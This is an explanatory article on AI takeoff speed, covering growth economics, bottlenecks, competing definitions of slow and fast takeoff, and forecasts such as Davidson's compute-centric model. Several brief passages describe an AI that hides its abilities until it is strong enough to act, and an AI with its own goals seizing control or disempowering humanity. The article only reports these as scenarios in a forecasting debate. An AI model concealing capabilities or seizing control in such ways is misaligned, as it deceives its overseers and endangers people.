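# AI takeoff speed and economic bottlenecks: how slow and fast takeoff are defined, measured and argued over, and who gains

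## The growth economics behind the idea of a takeoff

AI takeoff is the passage from artificial intelligence (AI) with limited effect on the economy to AI that transforms it. The term covers two processes that can run at different speeds. Capability takeoff is the improvement of AI systems around human level, whether or not anyone uses them. Impact takeoff is the growth of their effect on output, or on some other part of the world. A company might own a system that can do most office work but barely affects national output, because customers have not reorganised their work around it or because there are too few chips to run it for everyone. Much of the dispute about takeoff speed is over which bottleneck of this kind matters most, a question economists had tools to study long before modern AI.

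### Why the speed matters

Two takeoffs can end in the same place but have very different transition costs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and they think it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change. They use the labour market as their example and cite the China Shock as a precedent, when a surge of Chinese imports put many American manufacturing workers out of work in the 2000s. They also expect regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures to lag behind the technology.

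Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may not speed up remedies as much as dangers. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person after another. They acknowledge that the extra pace might matter less in cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of the AI systems.

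Faster growth also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability, however it is measured, doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 19 percent more capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, whether between states or inside a single government, depend on rough parity and fail once one party can plan and act far better than everyone else.

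Who gains income from a takeoff depends on which input is scarce while it goes on, since the owners of that input can charge for it. Identifying that input takes a little production theory.

### Output, capital and labour

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, is the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. Economists divide the inputs behind it into labour, the work people do, and capital, which covers machines, buildings, software and computer chips. A production function gives the quantity of output that can be produced from given quantities of inputs.

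In a simple model, an economy with *K* machines and *L* workers produces output equal to the square root of *K* × *L*. With 100 machines and 100 workers, it produces 100 units. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 200. Doubling only the machines raises output to about 141, because each worker now has more machines than one person can use well.

The same rule also determines incomes. A 101st worker would add about half a unit of output, and economists call that addition the marginal product of labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that pay tends towards this amount in a competitive market, because a rival firm will make a better offer to anyone who earns less and an employer will lay off anyone who costs more. So each worker here earns half a unit, and the hundred of them earn 50. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to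 workers, is therefore 50 percent, and the rest is the capital share.

### How far one input can replace another

If machines become ten times more plentiful and workers do not, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the concept independently in 1932 and 1933, according to the teaching text *The Elasticity of Substitution*. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2, whereas an increase of half a percent would make it 0.5.

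The table applies four elasticities of substitution to the same economy. The formulas are chosen to give the same result at the starting point, so all differences to the right of it come only from the elasticity.

| Case | Elasticity | Output | 100 machines, 100 workers | 1,000 machines, 100 workers | 10,000 machines, 100 workers | Labour share with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | (*K* + *L*) / 2 | 100 | 550 | 5,050 | 9% |
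| Unit elasticity | 1 | √(*K* × *L*) | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Partial complements | 0.5 | 2*KL* / (*K* + *L*) | 100 | 182 | 198 | 91% |
| Strict complements | 0 | the smaller of *K* and *L* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, each extra machine adds the same amount to output. Each worker still earns half a unit, but labour's share of income shrinks because the machines produce so much more. With an elasticity of substitution of one (the Cobb-Douglas case), each extra machine still adds to output, but less than the one before, and the shares of income going to workers and machines stay constant.

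The results are very different when the elasticity is below one. At 0.5, output cannot pass 200 however many machines the economy builds, and workers collect nearly all of the income because labor is scarce. Strict complements are the limiting case. Trammell and Korinek give the examples of left and right shoes, and of bicycle frames and wheels, where an extra frame without extra wheels does not make another bicycle. All four rows are constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) functions. A Minneapolis Fed teaching note derives perfect substitutes, unit elasticity and strict complements from a single formula by changing one parameter.

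In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today at no more than one, so the scarcer factor holds output back. They see the central question as whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The elasticity could change over time, and it may differ between settings. Evidence about the elasticity between machines and workers in the whole economy settles little about the elasticity between researchers and computing power inside an AI laboratory.

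### Binding constraints

A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input whose scarcity currently limits the pace, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably handle 300 miles an hour, but the car can go only as fast as its other parts allow.

If a laboratory comes up with 100 ideas a week but has enough compute (computing power) to test only 20 and enough staff to deploy only 5, it deploys 5 a week. An AI system that produces ten times more ideas doesn't change that number, and neither does ten times more compute. Ten times more deployment staff raises it to 20 rather than 50, because compute then becomes the binding constraint.

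This is strictly true only if all the ideas are equally good. If they vary, a laboratory with 1,000 to choose from can pick a better 5, so more ideas would still help somewhat. In real bottlenecks, more of the plentiful input can usually make up for a little of the scarce one, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily it does so.

The same logic applies to whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slow sectors, such as many services, take up more of it. Weak-link models apply this idea to AI by treating unautomated tasks as the slow sector.

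### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays the same, so each doubling takes as long as the last. At a growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The first row roughly matches historical US growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts that growth at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification, antibiotics and the computer. The other two rows matter because the best-known definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

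In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which every doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on. Technology reaches 2 times its starting level in year 10, 4 times in year 15 and 8 times in year 17.5, and infinitely many doublings occur before year 20. An exponential path with the same first doubling would reach only 4 times the starting level by year 20. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some input that the formula leaves out would limit growth first, and the formula can't be used to predict when.

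Researchers and forecasters define "explosive growth" and "intelligence explosion" in different ways. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses "explosive" for any superexponential growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising, however fast or slow it is. Forecasters often use it for output growth of about 30 percent a year or more, even if that rate is steady. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less.

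Steady exponential growth looks like the natural state of an economy only if one looks at rich countries over the last two centuries. Trammell and Korinek also plot world output per person since 1500, and there the growth rate clearly rises as one country after another industrialises. They do not treat either chart as a forecast. The long record shows that growth rates can change, but it gives no reason to expect that AI in particular will change them.

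### Why a feedback loop need not explode

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. The first half describes a feedback loop. The second half does not follow from it, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. A standard equation from growth theory holds both forces:

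*g* = θ × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* its growth rate, *R* the research effort and θ a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is larger, the research needed for each further 1 percent improvement rises faster as technology advances.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each doubling of *A* also doubles the amount of research they do. Suppose also that λ is one and the first doubling takes a year.

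- With β = 2, the top of the fraction doubles while the bottom quadruples. The growth rate halves at every doubling, the next two doublings take two years and then four, and progress fades even though the loop never breaks.
- With β = 1 the two forces cancel, and technology goes on doubling every year.
- With β = 0.5 the growth rate rises by 41 percent at every doubling. This path is hyperbolic, and it reaches its vertical line after about 3.4 years.

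The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage rise in the level of technology that follows a 1 percent rise in cumulative research effort. It is 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three cases above. Progress accelerates while the ratio stays above one, unless something else limits it. Chan and colleagues use the same threshold.

A loop has several links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI gets more research done. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 percent change in another, and multiply the elasticities along the loop. If one link has an elasticity of 1 and the next 0.3, a 1 percent gain at the start of the loop comes back as a gain of only 0.3 percent. Links can also weaken over time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can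 improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, and no improvement can get it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that later stalls. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop that can counteract this weakening, in which higher output pays for more research.

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose while productivity per researcher fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate from the same work that corresponds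 to a β of about 3. At that value, and with λ still at one, the closed loop above would fizzle quickly, with the growth rate falling to a quarter at each doubling. But this estimate is an average over all human research, and AI software may have a quite different β.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge this finding in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen, but that firms grew less for a given growth in patents. This does not overturn the earlier result, because patents are a rough count of ideas and a patent today may cover a smaller advance than one from 1980. It does separate producing ideas from turning them into output, two steps that the equation merges. If Bloom and colleagues are right, research itself is becoming less productive, and automated researchers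 would have to outpace that decline. Additional researchers of any kind would help much less if Fort and colleagues are right that more of the problem lies in turning ideas into output.

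## Slow and fast takeoff defined by the growth of output

New ideas and economic output can grow at different rates, so anyone timing a takeoff has to choose which to measure. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition based on output. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If no four-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Christiano applied the same ratio to other lengths, so a slow takeoff would also have an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

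World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. So even in a "slow" takeoff, the world economy would grow much faster than it has ever grown.

### Two invented economies

Both economies in this table start at 100 and reach 740 after eight years.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
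|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual economy | 100 | 103 | 108 | 119 | 140 | 175 | 240 | 370 | 740 |
| Sudden economy | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 118 | 126 | 140 | 740 |

The gradual economy's output more than doubles in four years, from 108 in year 2 to 240 in year 6. Its first one-year doubling starts only in year 7, so its takeoff is slow. The sudden economy fails the test because its output in year 7 is only 28 percent above its level four years earlier, and then more than quintuples in a year.

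The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. The sudden economy also doubles between year 4 and year 8, but only because that interval contains the jump. If the intervals could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow.

Historical growth has nearly always been slow by this kind of test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of past world output for times when output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times that number. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never previously doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though the records for that period are very sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not one of the cases, so it was slow by this standard.

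### Why the slow case has larger effects earlier

In year 7 the gradual economy produces 2.6 times as much as the sudden one. If two takeoffs reach the same point at the same time, the slow one has had more effect on the world at every stage before then. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, shows this by overlaying the two curves, with the "slow" one higher throughout. People who hear "slow takeoff" tend to assume that powerful AI is a long way off, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

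Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, thinks this way of drawing the curves is unfair. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that it holds the arrival of superintelligence fixed and compares what happens before it. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so their scenario may bring large effects later than his, measured from today. He is right that the comparison depends on which date is held fixed, and the table above fixes the end date. But the definition doesn't need this assumption, since it concerns only the order of the two doublings.

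Christiano expects the gradual path because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, and because slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build tools, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every step. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still found a small design change that opened up a huge range of abilities, so AI developers may run into one too. The chimpanzee case shows that a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how often jumps happen when companies earn money from every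 intermediate improvement.

### No takeoff

World output might also never double in a single year. Matthew Barnett's survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, calls this third possibility "no takeoff" and describes it as growth that never reaches a very high level, perhaps 30 percent in one year. Even if AI research produced superintelligent computers, the economy might grow only moderately faster than it does today.

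Very different economies would have no takeoff under this description. One could grow at a steady 25 percent a year, doubling in size about every three years, while another could stay at 3 percent.

### Clock time, growth modes and the 30 percent threshold

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by AI capability instead of output. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that he measures the time a system takes to go from roughly human level to far exceeding the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

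Bostrom's scheme defines capability takeoff, while Christiano's defines impact takeoff. Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in six months, and the economy then doubles within a year. Bostrom's scheme counts this as a moderate takeoff, regardless of how the economy grew beforehand. Under Christiano's definition, it is slow if weaker AI had already doubled world output over four years, and fast if it hadn't.

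Bostrom's measure also requires a moment at which AI becomes "human-level", which is hard to identify if AI overtakes people at some tasks years before others. Tobias Baumann, another writer on AI risk, avoids this problem by defining takeoff speed as how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises. Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could automate 20 percent of jobs to AI that could automate all of them.

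The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. Machine intelligence might start another, with output doubling in months. Yet people often put Hanson on the "slow" side, because his dispute with Yudkowsky was more about concentration than speed. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, while Yudkowsky expected a single system to outstrip the rest of the world. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that one of Hanson's models, with conservative assumptions, takes growth from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent. An economy that settled at 40 percent would double about every two years, so it would complete a four-year doubling but never a one-year doubling.

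Erdil and Besiroglu would call that economy explosive. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown 36 percent but still be below its old peak. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and advise against high confidence in that figure. Their threshold lies between Christiano's two markers, since steady growth of 30 percent a year doubles output in about 2.6 years. Because it measures only whether growth gets that high, it cannot distinguish a gradual approach from a sudden one.

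Two people can therefore give different answers about takeoff speed while agreeing about everything that will happen. Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They find that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions.

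### The decisive moment may come before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the contact author for the AI Impacts history, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and firms have to design products, test them and build factories. But taking over a government might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. The superpowers might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it, and it would then affect the balance of power long before it affected GDP.

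Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose descendants and institutions would shape the following centuries. But world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

Christiano disputed the dates. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate doubles a population in 500 years, which was very fast by earlier standards. On this reading, the acceleration was well under way during the conquests. Kokotajlo later gave the example less weight but kept his conclusion. Christiano also expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy one generation and raise output before a much better one arrived.

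Kokotajlo's replacement definition calls a takeoff slower the more the period before the point of no return contains five things:

- smaller AI failures that people can learn from
- a variety of AI systems, rather than copies of one
- widespread concern about the risks
- capabilities spread over many projects
- a world that has already become strange

He admits that nobody could measure this precisely, which makes it much worse for settling a bet, but it is closer to what a government preparing for AI would want to know. Christiano's definition can still usefully describe the economy even if Kokotajlo is right, but a government that relied on the four-year doubling as its warning might wait too long.

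### Smooth progress can look sudden in GDP

AI output can grow quickly for years without much effect on total output because it starts small. Critics have argued that even a steady technical advance would therefore look like a fast takeoff, because its effect would not be visible in GDP until AI was about to overtake the rest of the economy.

Christiano replies that whether takeoff is slow or fast depends on how fast AI output grows, with the dividing line at roughly a tripling every year. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output, which grows by 3 percent a year. If AI output triples annually, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces about as much as people do. Total output is by then 2.2 times its level four years earlier, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples annually, that doubling starts when AI produces only about half as much as people do. Total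 output is then 1.7 times its level four years earlier, so the takeoff is fast.

Both paths are smooth, so the critics are right that the definition doesn't detect technical jumps. Christiano thinks real takeoffs would be slower than the sum suggests, because people and AI produce more together than the total of what each could produce alone, which brings some of the gains forward. One critic considers this effect small enough to ignore. How far people and AI complement each other depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between them.

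Christiano gave fast takeoff about a 30 percent chance when he proposed his definition. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly for scenarios close to the boundary, and gave less than 10 percent to a very abrupt jump. Because so much of the probability is near the boundary, small changes in measurement can decide whether a scenario counts as slow or fast.

Growth in output is also hard to measure. If AI makes half of a basket of goods far cheaper, the other half soon accounts for nearly all of the basket's cost. An output index built on that basket would be almost the same whether the first half had become ten times cheaper or ten thousand times cheaper. Christiano accepts that takeoff may be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how they value the research that AI itself does. He would prefer to use the values that imaginary alien accountants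 would assign after working out what everything on Earth was worth in the long run. He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely on that measure, which no statistical agency can publish.

### Regulation can keep GDP flat

Governments can stop AI from raising output in housing or medicine without stopping it from becoming more powerful. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises this objection and suggests that the debate needs a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools and little extra wealth. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky says that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. He expects regulation to delay self-driving cars too, but it would not delay an AI able to destroy humanity.

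One reply to the first of these critics was to use other measures, since some other statistic could have shown computers replacing typists even though GDP did not. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that much of the economy can be improved without a long approval process, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data centre. Some countries may refuse to build these things, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them will. One country that allows AI-driven construction might be enough to raise world output, if it is large or grows fast enough. Regulation is therefore a better argument for a delay than for permanently flat output, although Yudkowsky's scenario requires a delay of only a few years.

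The delay could also be deliberate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI that hides its abilities until it is strong enough to act. Output would then grow more slowly than the technology allowed, and there would be little economic warning. Christiano's definition would correctly classify this takeoff as fast, but only afterwards.

### Whether growth describes the dispute at all

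Christiano described fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. Yudkowsky doesn't recognise this as his view. In the 2021 exchange he expects growth to stay at about 5 percent until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so no one would record a year of 3,000 percent growth. He would accept the definition if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling, and he is confident that no four-year doubling would come before that. But he finds it odd to describe such an event in terms of GDP, and suspects that doing so hides the real disagreement.

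Christiano objects that a view on which nothing unusual happens until the end is very hard to test. He thinks Yudkowsky should say beforehand what he expects if he wants credit when events surprise people. The two looked for a bet and got as far as considering whether the world economy would grow 10 percent in a year. Christiano thought this very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from the pandemic, but agreed that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Such a year would be useful evidence against Yudkowsky's expectations, but its absence would be much less informative, because slow takeoff also begins with a period of ordinary growth.

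### AI revenue before explosive growth

In 2023 Christiano suggested a measure that could provide evidence sooner, the revenue general AI systems earn before AI is powerful enough to double world output every year. This revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year on the slow view and is smaller on the fast view. For the fast view he guessed anywhere from $10 million, earned by a few people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

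That range covers six factors of ten. If, on the fast view, revenue is equally likely to stop growing within each of them, there is a one-third chance that it stops below $1 billion and a two-thirds chance that it stops below $100 billion. On the slow view, revenue should pass both levels. So reaching $1 billion should shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5, and reaching $100 billion should shift them by a factor of 3 in total.

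Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the procedure. He believes that the systems behind a takeoff will work differently from today's language models, so his view implies nothing about what language models will earn. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly a radioactive substance decays. He added that revenue of $1 billion was never in doubt, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that earlier AI won't transform the world first. He said that if Byrnes expected revenue to level off, Byrnes should say where, and explain why $1 trillion was possible and $10 trillion was not.

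Byrnes has a good case against the even spread, which puts a lot of probability on outcomes that few people expected. His objection gets weaker as revenue rises, because anyone who forecasts that AI will stall before it transforms the economy has to place the stall at some level above current revenue.

The AI company Anthropic had run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales up a recent period to a full year. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Anthropic is only one developer, so these figures are a lower bound for the industry, but $81 billion alone covers almost four of the six factors of ten. Someone who began with even odds and accepted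 Christiano's spread would now give fast takeoff a probability of about 26 percent.

Anthropic's revenue is still less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion a year. Christiano said that revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Anthropic's revenue is in that lower range. He also thought that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because a company that uses its own AI makes no sale. On the cost side, EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, with about half due by the end of 2030.

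The growth rate suggests a fast takeoff instead. Christiano had guessed that AI revenue was growing two to four times a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Growing from $81 billion to $10 trillion would take between three and a half and seven years at Christiano's rate, but less than two at twelve times a year. If AI output as a whole kept growing that fast until it rivalled human output, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's original rule, whose dividing line is close to a tripling.

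Few companies keep growing this fast as they get larger, and some of Anthropic's gains may have come from competitors. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*).

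## Slow and fast takeoff defined by the input in short supply

Growth in output or revenue shows how fast AI is changing the economy, but not what limits the pace. Two countries could each grow only 6 percent a year, one because its AI systems are too weak and the other because regulators have yet to approve the strong systems it already has. A more capable model might transform the first country within months but do almost nothing for the second.

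### Fast capability with slow impact, and the reverse

Tom Davidson, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separated capability takeoff from impact takeoff in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Suppose AI passes through the range of human ability in a year, but regulation and safety worries keep it out of most workplaces and ease only over decades. Capability takeoff is then fast and impact takeoff slow. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders would see little of this progress in capability until a laboratory released something.

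Many AI researchers expect at least some of this secrecy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

Impact can also grow faster than capability if better systems take less time to adopt. Suppose a developer finishes a weak system in year 0 that takes ten years to adopt, a better one in year 6 that takes five years, and a very strong one in year 10 that takes one year. All three come into wide use in year 10 or 11, so the economy gets ten years of technical progress almost at once. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until an AI with goals of its own suddenly takes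 control by force.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AI systems do what their developers intend, he expects their use to take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent. He gives a 15 percent chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy.

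### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing capacity to run a copy for every worker the AI replaces.

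The summary published by Open Philanthropy calls 20 percent a fairly arbitrary starting point. At 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving cars might start the measured period, and at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy before the period began. The 20 percent starting point corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that workers received out of world output of about $100 trillion.

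The length of the takeoff is then a distance divided by a speed. Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute rises eightfold if algorithmic efficiency, computing per dollar and the training budget all double. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

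The range is wide because the evidence is indirect and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more steps of that size might cover the distance, which makes the gap about 90,000-fold.
- People with brains 10 percent larger score about 5 IQ points higher. If that held for a brain ten times larger, it would gain 120 points, which suggests a gap of only 10 to 100.
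- The tasks within a job are tangled together, so AI good enough to take over a fifth of them might already be close to taking over the rest.
- Some work takes months to complete, and AI may need training on equally long tasks to learn it. The gap would then exceed 100,000.

Davidson calculated the speed in stages.

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment, in a simple sum | 8 years |
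| Rising human investment, with more of the delays | 12 years |
| AI's own contribution to research and output as well | 5 years |
| 10,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs (median) | 3 years |

In the simple calculation, developers achieve the first tenfold increase in effective compute by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. The remaining 1,000-fold increase takes almost eight years, with effective compute multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

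AI then speeds up the crossing by taking over part of the research. If it automates half the tasks, researchers can focus on the other half and get twice as much done. Running many more AI systems on the automated half raises the total further, but to no more than eight times the original amount, because people still have to do the other half. That limit follows from Davidson's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how well one can replace another, is about two-thirds.

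Davidson's random draws give a shorter takeoff than his best guesses for two reasons. He threw out combinations that implied AI was already automating more of the economy than it was, which reduced the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The middle 80 percent of the results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for what he had left out, including sudden jumps and delays in deployment. Provided that AI reaches the endpoint by 2100, he gave these odds:

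| Takeoff lasting less than | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 10% |
| 1 year | about 25% |
| 3 years | about 50% |
| 10 years | about 80% |

He described the three-month figure as especially shaky. He put about 15 percent on a takeoff shorter than a year even if progress stays continuous, so most of his probability for such a takeoff doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. He partly disagreed with Christiano, who had argued that takeoff would probably be both continuous and slow.

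The result depends most on how much computing it takes to train AI that can do every task. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering the median to 10^31 shortens the typical takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7, partly because it leaves less room for a large gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them.

### What the model left out

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argued that much of Davidson's evidence about the gap was evidence about something else. The reviewer thought the gap should run from the useful task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest. The computing needed to turn a weak Go program into a champion is little guide to the size of that gap, because AI had already beaten everyone at Go when it still could not begin many other jobs. The reviewer also regarded the comparisons of brains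 and of language tests as lower bounds, and thought Davidson should have used the highest of them instead of, in effect, averaging them. If the reviewer is right, the gap is larger than Davidson thought, and takeoff would be slower.

The same reviewer nevertheless saw a good chance of a much faster takeoff, because a new technique might produce a leap that measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture. One example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer compared the exercise to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and suggested testing the takeoff model by starting it in 2012 and seeing how well it predicted the following decade.

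Two omissions directly affect the takeoff speed. By default, Davidson's model didn't let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think, although he estimated that this would bring full automation about five years closer. The model also had no delay between developing an AI system and using it. The reviewer pointed out that runaway growth is impossible unless this delay shrinks towards zero, since an improvement can't speed up the next one until it is put to use. Davidson acknowledged that he had left out such delays and had not modelled data at all.

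### The inputs compared with 2026

Investment rose earlier than the model predicted. Davidson assumed that spending would jump at a "wake-up", when AI could readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. Astral Codex Ten reported that he expected this around 2034, a date it already described in 2023 as far too late. AI may well be able to do 6 percent of these tasks now, but Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments shows that investors did not wait for it to earn close to $3 trillion a year.

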